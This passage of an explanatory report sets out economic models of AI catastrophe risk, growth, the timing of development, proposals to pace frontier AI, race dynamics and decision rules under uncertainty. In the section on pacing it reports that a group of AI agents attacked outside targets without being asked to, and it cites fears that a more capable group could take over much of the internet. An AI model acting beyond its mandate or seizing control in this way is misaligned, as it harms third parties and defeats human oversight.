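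Jones doesn't expect AI companies to spend the right amount without intervention. He told Gilson that they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company thinks that it may be safer than its rivals and that slowing down alone would achieve nothing, so they all race. Among other measures, he suggests taxing the specialised chips that AI runs on to fund safety research.

### Whether faster growth could lower the risk

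Both of Jones's papers treat a world without advanced AI as safe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) instead assumes that people already have technologies that could destroy them, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. If so, staying at the current level of technology is dangerous too, because a risk of only 0.1% a year adds up to a 63% chance of catastrophe over 1,000 years.

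The first argument is that faster progress shortens the time the world spends at risk. If the world has to pass through a stage of technology that lasts 50 years and carries a 0.2% yearly risk of extinction, the total risk is about 10%. If progress were twice as fast, the stage would last 25 years and the total risk would be about 5%. Faster progress may make next year more dangerous, because it brings the worst part of the stage closer, but it still lowers the total risk.

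Faster growth helps only if a safer stage lies ahead, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second argument gives a reason to expect one. As in Jones's model, richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they give up more consumption for safety. Early on, people accept dangerous technologies because they badly need the income. Later they pay for protection, and the yearly risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that some economists see in pollution. The prospect of a richer future also makes it worth spending more on safety today.

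In their worked example, the yearly risk is about 0.1% today, peaks in about 25 years and then declines towards zero, and humanity has a 65% chance of never causing its own catastrophe. If technology jumped ten years ahead, that chance would rise by only about 0.7 percentage points. So even where the argument works, the safety gain from a decade of extra progress can be small. A more recent version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

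Among other conditions, the argument requires γ to be above 1. Otherwise people keep wanting more consumption so strongly that the risk never falls fast enough, and catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, whatever the rate of growth. The risk must also fall if people hold their consumption fixed and spend all the gains from growth on protection. If it didn't, growing richer wouldn't help.

A third condition matters most for AI. The time argument applies to dangers that come from having a technology, such as a stockpile of warheads that could be launched in any year, but not in the same way to dangers that come from developing one, such as switching on a new AI system that might escape control. A person who plays six rounds of Russian roulette runs the same risk whether they take an hour or a year, though stopping early would avoid the remaining rounds. If running several experiments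 at once makes each more dangerous, perhaps because the same few safety researchers have to check them all, faster progress can raise the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this and point out that Jones's model of AI is of the roulette type.

The argument also assumes that governments respond well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which they don't. The yearly risk is the level of technology multiplied by a policy factor, which falls as 1 ÷ (1 + t)² after t years, however fast technology advances. If technology grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + t, the total risk over all time is finite and humanity may survive. If it grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, the total risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain, because safety policy doesn't speed up with technology.

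Rivalry is a good reason to doubt that policy will keep up. A commenter on an early draft, in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, pointed out that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and may do so however rich they are. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competition between AI companies. In the model, wealth alone doesn't determine how much the companies spend on safety. Giving every company more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but it can either raise or lower the danger, depending on whether resources are above or below a certain level.

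According to a *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the early draft tied extinction risk to consumption, whereas the worst risks plausibly come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since made the risk depend directly on technology, and believe the new model withstands his criticism. The change addresses his objection about the source of the risk, but the model still relies on rich societies choosing to pay for safety.

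Another critic, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, suggested that the argument fails if the peak of the risk is high enough, as it might be with AI. Crossing a high peak quickly is still safer than crossing it slowly, so the peak's height alone doesn't defeat the argument. But the objection succeeds if people can use the time before the peak to lower it, for example by solving safety problems that take years of research whatever the state of technology.

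Finally, the result is about speeding up all technology evenly. The model gives no reason to think it safe to speed up AI while vaccines, security and regulation advance at their old pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also do not oppose regulation, since in their model growth makes people safer partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. Their argument against halting economic growth in general is fairly strong, but it is much weaker when applied to slowing the most dangerous AI projects.

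### Objections to the welfare calculations

The $10 million value of a life is estimated from people's choices about small risks and is less reliable for large ones. Jones's spending model partly allows for this, because each extra dollar spent on safety is a greater sacrifice than the last. But the cut-offs in *The A.I. Dilemma* rely on extending the figure to risks of 30% or more, where there is little evidence of what people would choose.

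The figure could also be too low because it reflects only what people will pay to protect themselves. Extinction would also kill their children and end everything they hoped to leave behind. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same odds in both cases. He recognises that many people consider extinction worse, a view that would lower the acceptable risk.

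In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) give a reason for the difference. Parents who might die can still hope that their children will live, but no family can protect itself against extinction by having more children. In their model, purely selfish people discount the future by their own risk of death plus the risk of extinction. Members of a family that stays the same size and cares equally about every generation discount it only by the risk of extinction. If the yearly risk of death is 1% and the risk of extinction is 0.1%, selfish people discount the future at 1.1% and members of such a family at 0.1%. Raising the extinction risk to 1.1% nearly doubles the selfish rate, to 2.1%, and multiplies the family's rate by eleven, to 1.1%.

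This leads to a paradox in which people who believe that extinction is likely become more impatient, so they have less reason to invest in preventing it. The argument is convincing for dangers that the investment can't affect. Someone who expects an asteroid to strike in 20 years has less reason to pay for AI safety work that takes 30. But when the spending reduces the danger itself, a larger danger also makes the spending more valuable. In Jones's model, raising the risk from 1% to 2% raises the best level of spending. The paradox may help explain why a fatalistic society does too little to prevent extinction, but it doesn't show that greater danger generally justifies less prevention.

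Jones's baseline also leaves out everyone not yet born. Including them raises the best level of spending, but its effect on whether to develop AI at all is less predictable. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, giving the future more weight lowers the extinction risk worth accepting for a singularity from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2 and AI doesn't affect mortality. If AI halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. In that case, the discount rate is 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it, so the future is worth about 11 times as much with AI, enough to justify a very high risk of extinction.

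Few people would accept the conclusion that longer lives justify a 91% chance of extinction. It depends on AI halving mortality permanently, on people never getting the same medical advances another way, and on a discount rate very close to zero. At a discount rate of 0.05% a year, half of the future's value lies more than 1,300 years ahead. The result is better evidence of how the model behaves at extreme settings than of how much risk longer lives would justify.

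Extreme outcomes can dominate these averages in a more general way. The economist Martin Weitzman made this argument about climate change, and notes on a 2023 talk by Jones from the Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance (2023) link to his paper on "fat tails", meaning probabilities that shrink slowly as losses grow. Suppose that a disaster ten times as large is only five times as rare:

| Loss | Probability | Expected loss |
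|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1% | $1 billion |
| $1 trillion | 0.2% | $2 billion |
| $10 trillion | 0.04% | $4 billion |
| $100 trillion | 0.008% | $8 billion |

Each row contributes twice as much as the one above it, so the total depends mostly on the rarest disasters, which people know least about. If the losses have no upper limit, the expected loss is infinite, and any finite cost of prevention appears justified. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that this result holds only under narrow assumptions about the probabilities and people's aversion to risk.

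The models of AI count death as zero welfare, so the loss from extinction is finite. But an infinite benefit can still decide the result. If γ is 1 or less, a singularity brings infinite welfare, and even a 1% chance of it outweighs a 99% chance of extinction. An analyst who rejects that conclusion also has reason to distrust calculations decided by an infinite loss. Limiting both the gain and the loss, as Jones does with γ at 2, is more sensible, although the answer then depends on where the analyst sets the limits.

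### Whether growth is the right measure

Some economists reject the question these models are used to answer. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) write from the post-growth school, which holds that rich countries should stop pursuing GDP growth. They argue that economic activity uses energy and materials that the planet can't keep supplying, and that extra income does little for people whose needs are already met. They expect that AI-driven growth would increase environmental damage even if AI made production more efficient, because people would use the savings to produce and consume more.

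Their alternative is to aim for enough instead of as much as possible. Society would try to reach minimum standards in areas such as health, education and equality while staying within limits on climate change, water use and other environmental pressures. Policies would include caps on data centres' energy use, non-profit ownership of AI laboratories, and a preference for AI tools that people direct over agents that act on their own.

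The growth models already reflect part of this critique. They maximise welfare rather than GDP, and with γ at 2 or more, extra consumption in rich countries has little value. In Jones's model, even unlimited wealth justifies an extinction risk of only 7%, so a defender of growth can justify a higher risk only by appealing to longer lives. The post-growth economists have a stronger case about what the models omit. Jones's model includes only consumption and length of life, so an AI that made people richer but left them lonely, powerless or without purpose would count as a complete success.

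O'Neill and colleagues also argue that AI built in an economy devoted to endless growth would learn to pursue growth at the expense of humanity. This is the weakest part of their case. Developers compete for profit, which may well make them careless, but they don't train models to maximise GDP. Nor would a different economic goal automatically make AI safe. Growiec and Prettner describe an AI that stops providing something people need, such as fresh water, because its goal omits it and providing it uses resources. A list of minimum standards could have the same gap, though an AI that stops once it has met its targets would probably do less damage than one that never stops.

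Ending growth also doesn't remove existing dangers. If Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right that a constant level of technology still carries some yearly risk, a society that stopped growing would have to keep reducing that risk in other ways. The post-growth proposals might help by funding public goods and restricting risky uses of AI, but O'Neill and colleagues don't estimate by how much. Their criticism of growth is also directed at wealthy nations. In both their framework and Jones's, extra consumption is still worth a great deal to people who can't yet meet their basic needs.

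## Choosing the pace of development

People who want advanced AI can still choose to have it later. Delay means that everyone goes without the benefits in the meantime, but it can be worthwhile if people learn how dangerous the technology is before they depend on it, or if researchers use the time to make it safer.

Information about a risk is most valuable when a mistake would be permanent. Suppose a new technology would bring $100 billion a year but has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that a year of testing would reveal. If the flaw would cause $3 trillion of irreversible damage, testing costs $100 billion in delayed benefits and avoids an expected loss of $300 billion. If users could switch the technology off after $50 billion of damage, testing would avoid an expected loss of only $5 billion, and it would be better to start at once.

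### Learning by waiting and learning by using

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents an economic model of this choice. Each sector of an economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster that would damage every sector using it, and some of those sectors would be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but the longer none arrives, the less likely one becomes.

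In their example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. Such a disaster has a 37% chance of not having arrived after 20 years, so if those years pass quietly, the probability that one is still coming is:

(0.2 × 0.37) ÷ (0.2 × 0.37 + 0.8) ≈ 8%

After 40 quiet years it is about 3%. A sector should switch once the extra output from switching exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology. The sectors with the least to lose switch first and the others follow, so gradual adoption is best.

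More surprisingly, it can be better to adopt a more promising technology more slowly. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, the last sectors should switch after about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year, but after almost 60 when it improves by 3.8%. The table applies the model's formula to a sector where the yearly damage would be three times its output, after 40 years without a disaster. The figures are percentages of what the old technology would produce in a year.

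| Growth of new technology | Extra output from switching | Expected loss from switching | Switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | 27% | 19% | Yes |
| 3.8% a year | 105% | 172% | No |

The faster technology offers four times the gain but nine times the expected loss. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with the technology's power, since a more capable system does more harm when someone misuses it. With a discount rate of 4%, permanent damage adds up to 71 times the first year's damage if it grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8%.

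The 60-year figure depends on a growth rate very close to the discount rate and on the assumption that half the affected sectors could never switch back, so it should not be read as advice about AI. The result also reverses when the damage is smaller than the output, because people would then keep using the technology even after a disaster, and faster growth would be a reason to adopt it sooner. The analysis still supports the narrower point that great promise is not by itself a reason to hurry if the possible harm is large and permanent and grows with capability.

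The model is also about where people use a technology, not how fast developers improve it. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-risk sectors use AI freely while high-risk sectors wait. Without regulation, companies adopt AI too fast because they bear only part of the damage, and they may adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform.

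Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, however few sectors use the technology. In a 2025 paper, the economist Joshua Gans instead assumes that people learn about harms through use. According to Gans, this generally favours faster adoption, because restricting use delays the evidence.

An invented example shows why the assumption matters. Suppose an AI tool has a flaw that injures someone once in a million uses. With 1,000 uses a day, the first injury comes after nearly three years on average. With 100,000 uses a day, it comes after ten days. Either way, the flaw injures one person before anyone discovers it, so if the developer fixes it immediately, the slow release prevents no injuries and delays the benefits. But if the fix takes a month and people keep using the tool, the fast release injures about three more people, and the slow one probably no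 one else. If the first accident could be a pandemic, learning from it quickly would do little to make up for the harm.

Testing can reveal some of AI's harms, but others appear only once people use it. Tests before Mythos's release showed that it could attack software, whereas researchers had to observe clinicians using AI to find out that they lose skill. Waiting is therefore easier to justify for dangers that tests can reveal or that nobody can reverse, and wide use is easier to justify when the harms are small, visible and quick to repair.

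Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combined both kinds of learning in one model. In it, a regulator faces a company that knows at least as much about its technology as the regulator does, and that gains more from success or suffers less from failure than society does. The policy with the best worst-case result is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up its technology in each period. The regulator bases the cap on the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and adjusts how fast the cap rises as evidence arrives.

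The cap works even though the company has private information. If the company wants to go too fast, the cap stops it. If it goes more slowly than the cap allows, it has probably seen a danger, because a company keener than society to go ahead would not hold back without good reason. So the regulator doesn't need to tax or correct a company that stays below the cap. But the theorem doesn't determine how high the cap should be for AI, and the model has only one company, so it doesn't cover what happens when a rival ignores the limit.

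### Counting the people who die while others wait

If advanced AI would cure diseases, delaying it would mean more deaths as well as lost money. This point is central to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about its dangers for decades, compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, so going without superintelligence isn't safe either.

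His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. With a chance x that it kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, 1,400 would become 60 and the limit would fall to 33%.

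The 97% figure comes from comparing average lifespans, and Bostrom does not recommend taking that risk. A 3% chance of 1,400 years gives a slightly higher average than a certain 40 years, but very few people would give up the 40 years for that chance. Bostrom also tries models in which each extra year is worth less than the one before, and finds that high risks are still often worth accepting. Jones's cut-off for an AI that doubles lifespans was 29%. Much of the difference between the two figures therefore comes from how much longer Bostrom expects people to live.

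His more useful calculation is about timing. While people wait, safety research lowers the risk of the launch, but some of them die of other causes. Leaving aside the value of the extra year itself, waiting a year is worthwhile if:

(1 − risk next year) × share of people who survive the year > 1 − risk now

The table shows how far the risk must fall to justify a year's delay. A constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives people 40 more years on average. The last column instead uses the current death rate of about 0.8% of the world's population a year, or 62 million people (170,000 a day).

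| Risk if launched now | Risk after a year, 2.5% death rate | Risk after a year, 0.8% death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Below 2.6% | Below 4.2% |
| 20% | Below 17.9% | Below 19.4% |
| 50% | Below 48.7% | Below 49.6% |

If the risk is 5%, a year of safety work has to remove a large part of the danger before waiting saves lives, but at 50% it has to remove very little. Bostrom likewise favours launching almost immediately when the risk is low and waiting longer as it rises, though usually for less than ten years. The longest delays come when safety progress is moderate, because a short wait is enough if progress is very fast and waiting achieves little if it is very slow.

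The last column suggests that short delays do less harm than a constant death rate implies. Most people alive today are far from old age, so a constant 2.5% annual rate overstates deaths in the next few years about threefold. At the current death rate, lowering a 20% risk by one percentage point is more than enough to justify a year's delay for people now alive. Longer delays also become worthwhile under Bostrom's own assumptions when he discounts the future by 3% a year, because the centuries of extra life then count for less.

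For many settings, he recommends developing the capability quickly and then, once researchers can study the actual system, pausing briefly before full deployment. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

The deepest disagreement is about whose lives count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people now alive. Including future generations favours much more patience, because extinction would prevent all of them from existing, while a few years' delay would not. Bostrom accepts this and notes that his own 2003 work showed that very long delays could be best from that wider view. In the online discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not defend the narrower view as correct, but thought it could be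 one part of a more plausible one. The paper is therefore strongest as a reply to people who assume that delay has no downside.

### Proposals to slow down

In 2023 signatories of an open letter asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. According to IFP, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to pace the automation of AI research through international coordination. Pacing means slowing capability gains to leave time for safety work.

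Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that this has changed and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He gives two reasons for urgency. The first is that AI has been improving much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is that a group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets without being asked to, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

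Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping progress both infeasible and undesirable, and proposes laws that include a speed limit on AI improving AI. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

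Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning. A rule that slows every company equally keeps the leader in front, so Anthropic's support is weak evidence that the rule is good. But the heads of two rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, also responded favourably. Karpf's objection is a better argument for having governments set the pace than for having nobody set it.

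The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the most detailed set of possible rules in *How to pace the US frontier* in August 2026. The group wrote the proposals in about a week and calls them tentative.

| Rule | What a company must do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Use all its computing power to serve customers | It could prepare training data for later |
| Minimum shares | Devote, say, 70% of computing power to customers and 25% to published safety research | Some safety research also makes AI more capable |
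| Older models | Automate AI research only with models at least nine months old | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk limit | Keep existential risk below, say, 1% a month | Assessors must estimate the risk, and companies or governments may press them |

Publication is meant to stop companies from passing off other work as safety research. A company that used its safety share to make AI more capable would pay the full cost and then hand the results to its competitors. But a company that has to publish its code may keep its best methods out of the safety work, which would make that work less relevant to its newest models.

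The AI Futures Project prefers the risk limit if someone can run it well. Fixing shares of computing power adds most of its extra time while AI is still fairly weak. A risk limit slows developers most when the danger is greatest, and rewards them for choosing safer methods rather than just slower ones. The suggested limit is still very high. It would allow each company a one-in-a-hundred chance per month of permanently ending human control, while US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

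### What slowing down would have to achieve

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, tests whether a regulator could promise both a limit on monthly danger and a limit on delay. Like Trammell and Aschenbrenner, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, separates the danger of having a technology from the danger of developing it. State hazard is the danger per month of operating a model, and step hazard is the danger per step of capability gained. The total danger in a month is:

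hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × steps taken that month) × share that safety research has not removed

Some of the risk from AI comes with each advance in capability, and some builds up over time while the technology is in use without adequate safeguards. Slowing development doesn't by itself change the total risk from the advances, but it gives the second kind of risk longer to build up. A slower pace therefore helps only if safety research removes more risk than the extra months add.

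To get the probability of a catastrophe, Gan adds up the hazard over the whole period to get a total, H, and then uses:

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of 11.3%, not 12%, because a catastrophe can happen only once. The gap between H and the probability widens as the hazard rises, and a probability of 75% corresponds to an H of 1.39. Risk also adds up quickly under a small monthly limit. If three companies each ran a 1% hazard every month for 18 months, H would be 0.54 and the probability of catastrophe about 42%.

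Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the developer uses half its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. The probability of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control, is then 75%. Three quarters of that risk comes in the last three months, when the models are strongest and improving fastest.

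The regulator wants to keep the total hazard below about 0.05 a month without delaying any level of capability by more than a year. If nobody had done any safety research, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times that limit, so researchers must halve it almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year's delay. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings would take 34 months, and no policy could meet both goals.

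One policy that can keep them is for the developer to stop improving its models for a year and put all its computing power into safety research. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then make the original 18 months of progress at the original pace with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%. It puts the other 87.5% into safety research during those 18 months.

Both promises hold under this policy if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% if development proceeds at full speed. This comparison understates the policy's advantage because the 75% figure assumes more productive safety research. With research that productive, learning first lowers the probability to 2%.

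Under this policy, customers receive no service for 30 months. They lose all of the first two years' services but only 13% of the value over five years, because full service resumes after the 30 months and computing power keeps doubling every six months, so most of the five-year value comes in the later years. The 13% figure understates the loss for customers who need AI now. Better evidence about safety research would reduce the loss. If a regulator could rule out safety research being less productive than assumed, a 7.5-month learning period would be enough, and customers would lose 4.1% of the five-year value. The shorter period leaves an 8% risk rather than 2%, because it keeps less safety research in reserve.

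The 18 months, the 75% and the year's delay are judgments by the AI Futures Project, not measurements, and it offered its numbers "for the sake of example". Gan inferred the productivity of safety research from another of the project's guesses, that a good risk limit would lower the danger from 75% to about 40%. If the full-speed risk were instead 10%, the upper figure from the survey of AI researchers, and the hazards were scaled down in proportion, the 8% would fall to about 0.6%. Customers would then lose just as many services to remove about nine percentage points of risk instead of 67.

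The result also holds only if lessons from weaker models still apply to stronger ones. If half of those lessons became useless as AI improved, learning first would not fulfill both promises even at the assumed productivity. Research on stronger models might also be more productive. If it became three times as productive by the end and half of the early lessons became useless, the best time to start a year's pause would be month 9 instead of month 0. In the main scenario, however, a pause with the usual amount of safety research adds more danger than it removes if it starts after about month 16, because a dangerous model is already running by then.

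In Gan's model, limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power would raise the probability of catastrophe by about five percentage points if safety research achieved nothing. This is one of the better arguments against slowing down. The model also provides an answer to Amodei's question of what to do with the extra time. A pause is much more valuable if companies use it to learn how to make the next AI model safe than if they only serve customers.

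### Whether rivals would wait

The main objection to pacing is that rivals will keep going. If one country slows down and another doesn't, the world may get the same dangerous AI a little later, from a developer that cares less about safety. Amodei himself argues that authoritarian states must not build it first.

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could still slow down for a while. It puts the US lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and methods. The United States could speed up again if China came close. Racing might not protect the lead, since American companies can't yet stop a determined government from stealing their models. These arguments are reasonable for a delay of months, but they don't support a delay of many years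 by one country alone.

Bauschard (2026) agrees in *The Race to What?* that the United States can't simply stop, but questions how much a Chinese lead would matter. A slightly better model doesn't obviously bring military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy and allies. And if AI became powerful enough to make those things irrelevant, its owners might not be able to control it. This weakens the case for racing for a lead of a few months, but not the concern about a rival that gets much further ahead.

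Economists have modelled why companies or countries might race even when all of them expect to lose. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) calls the conditions that lead to this the "suicide region". Suppose the first of two rivals to deploy a powerful AI wins $100 billion if the AI is safe, but there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that hurts both equally. The table shows one rival's expected result in billions of dollars.

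| | Catastrophe costs each rival $1 trillion | Catastrophe costs each rival $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| It deploys first | −450 | −4,950 |
| The other deploys first | −500 | −5,000 |
| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 |

A side that is sure the other will deploy does $50 billion better by going first, however terrible the catastrophe, because it suffers the same shared loss either way. Tan concludes that greater danger doesn't deter a race, and that smaller disasters along the way won't stop it either.

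The bottom row shows how much depends on that certainty. Each rival would much rather have nobody deploy, so neither gains by going first if it trusts the other to hold back. Tan cites a 2025 model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon in which cooperation becomes stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. Rivals in that model can still choose restraint, while Tan's model describes a race already under way, so the two differ less in how much danger they assume than in whether rivals can still trust each other.

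Tan suggests changing the payoffs. If the winner had to share its prize equally, both rivals would expect to lose $475 billion whoever went first, so neither would have a reason to hurry. Legal liability could also work if it made the winner pay for both sides' losses, but those losses would be $2 trillion in this example, and no developer could pay for an extinction. Tan argues that liability still deters developers beforehand, because they can't know whether a failure would be small enough for courts to punish afterwards. This deterrence helps mainly with moderate disasters, since the largest would bankrupt the developer anyway.

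*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that dividing the same total resources among more companies shifts spending towards speed. One likely reason is that safety work protects every company, while only the winner collects the prize. Merging developers could therefore make AI safer, but it would also concentrate power, a risk that the experts in the Delphi study ranked among the most severe.

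*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion than Tan about whether danger deters racing. It models two companies that can change speed at any time, with danger rising as the leading company moves further ahead of safety research. Both may race forever when the risk is low, but endless racing is no longer a stable outcome once the risk is high enough. Faster safety research doesn't guarantee restraint, because some racing remains possible even if safety advances almost as fast as the companies can. Slowing down is also harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden, because a company can't respond to progress it can't see.

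In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simple race. They based their choices on their opponent's previous behaviour, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A game can't reproduce the pressures on a company or a government, but the result suggests that a trailing rival is the hardest to persuade to develop safely.

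These findings make outside inspection important. A company can slow down much more safely if evaluators inside its rivals can confirm that they have slowed down too. Verification is harder between countries because a government can hide data centres and tamper with monitoring equipment. The AI Futures Project expects that an international agreement could gain years or even decades, compared with about one year if the United States acted alone. But unused computing power would build up in the meantime, so AI could advance extremely fast if the agreement collapsed.

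## Deciding when the numbers are not agreed

Experts' estimates of how likely the worst AI harms are differ by factors of ten or more, and better data may be years away. Companies and governments still have to decide which models to release and which rules to adopt. Waiting for experts to agree is also a decision, because new models keep reaching users in the meantime.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues warn that governments which act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while governments that wait for conclusive data leave society exposed. The United Nations panel emphasises that the evidence may come too late to use. The problem is older than AI. In 1980 the British academic David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to control before anyone knows its effects, and hard to control afterwards because so much depends on it.

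The dilemma is weaker for measures that are easy to reverse or that produce evidence themselves. For example, a government could require developers to report serious incidents. The reports might give it useful data that it would otherwise lack, and if they didn't, it could repeal the rule and would have lost only some staff time. The table applies both tests to several decisions.

| Decision | Cost of reversing it | Evidence it produces |
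|---|---|---|
| Require incident reports | Low | Real failures and near misses |
| Let outside assessors work inside a developer | Low | Test results and internal records |
| Release a model to selected users first | Low, though other users wait | How the model behaves in real use |
| Regulate models above a certain training size | Moderate, because firms plan around the limit | Little, unless firms must also report |
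| Ban a type of model for years | High, because staff and investment leave | Almost none about real use |
| Let anyone download a model | Nobody can reverse it | A lot, but too late to withdraw the model |

Some of the missing evidence already exists inside companies. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know what safety problems arose in training and how their models performed in internal tests, while outsiders often don't. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes one way to share this knowledge. Four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, evaluate OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure workspace inside the company.

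Other evidence appears only when people use a model. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models trained to sound warm became 10–30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests hardly changed, so a government that relied on those tests would have missed the problem. The United Nations panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It recommends harder tests, better ways to examine models' internal workings, and tracking models after release.

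That seems right for common harms such as fraud or bad advice, but too optimistic for the worst ones. We can learn little from incident reports about a kind of disaster that has never happened, although near misses help. For loss of control, strong evidence may never arrive, so a government may have to choose an expensive measure without it.

Rules can also stay in force after the evidence behind them is out of date. Some laws give developers extra duties if they train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model's answers by using more computing power each time it runs, which such a limit doesn't count. Wang and colleagues recommend using technical measures of this kind sparingly, after weighing their risks, benefits and alternatives.

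OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments adopt widely accepted safeguards now, learn from experience and strengthen them as AI improves. This is reasonable, but governments also need an easy way to drop rules that fail. An expiry date would help, because lawmakers would have to defend a rule to keep it.

### Four rules for one decision

Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for choosing under uncertainty. Suppose a company has a model that is very good at biology, and nobody knows whether it would help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The company can release it to everyone, spend six months building safeguards while giving access only to vetted users such as vaccine researchers, or withhold it. The table gives invented results in billions of dollars.

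| | The model is safe | The model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | +40 | −1,000 |
| Vetted users first | +30 | −100 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |

**Expected value.** The company picks the option with the highest expected total. If the chance of danger is 1%, releasing to everyone is worth 0.99 × 40 − 0.01 × 1,000 = $29.6 billion, slightly more than the $28.7 billion from starting with vetted users. At 2%, starting with vetted users is better, with $27.4 billion compared with $19.2 billion. Withholding is best only if the chance of danger is above 23%.

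The best argument for this rule is that it weights every benefit and harm by its likelihood, so someone who follows it over many decisions will probably do better than someone who doesn't. The usual objection is that the rule requires a probability. Here the best choice changes when the risk reaches 1.1%, and no existing test can distinguish a 1% risk from a 2% risk.

The company may not need that much precision, because the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Starting with vetted users gives up about $5 billion if the chance of danger is 0.5%, but gains about $36 billion if the chance is 5%. A company that considers both figures plausible should start with vetted users.

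Under the best-known version of the **precautionary principle**, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. By that standard, the company should build safeguards without waiting for proof of danger, so it would first release the model to vetted users. A stronger version requires the company to show that the model is safe before releasing it. The case for this is that the developer knows the most about the model and profits from it, so it should bear the burden of proof.

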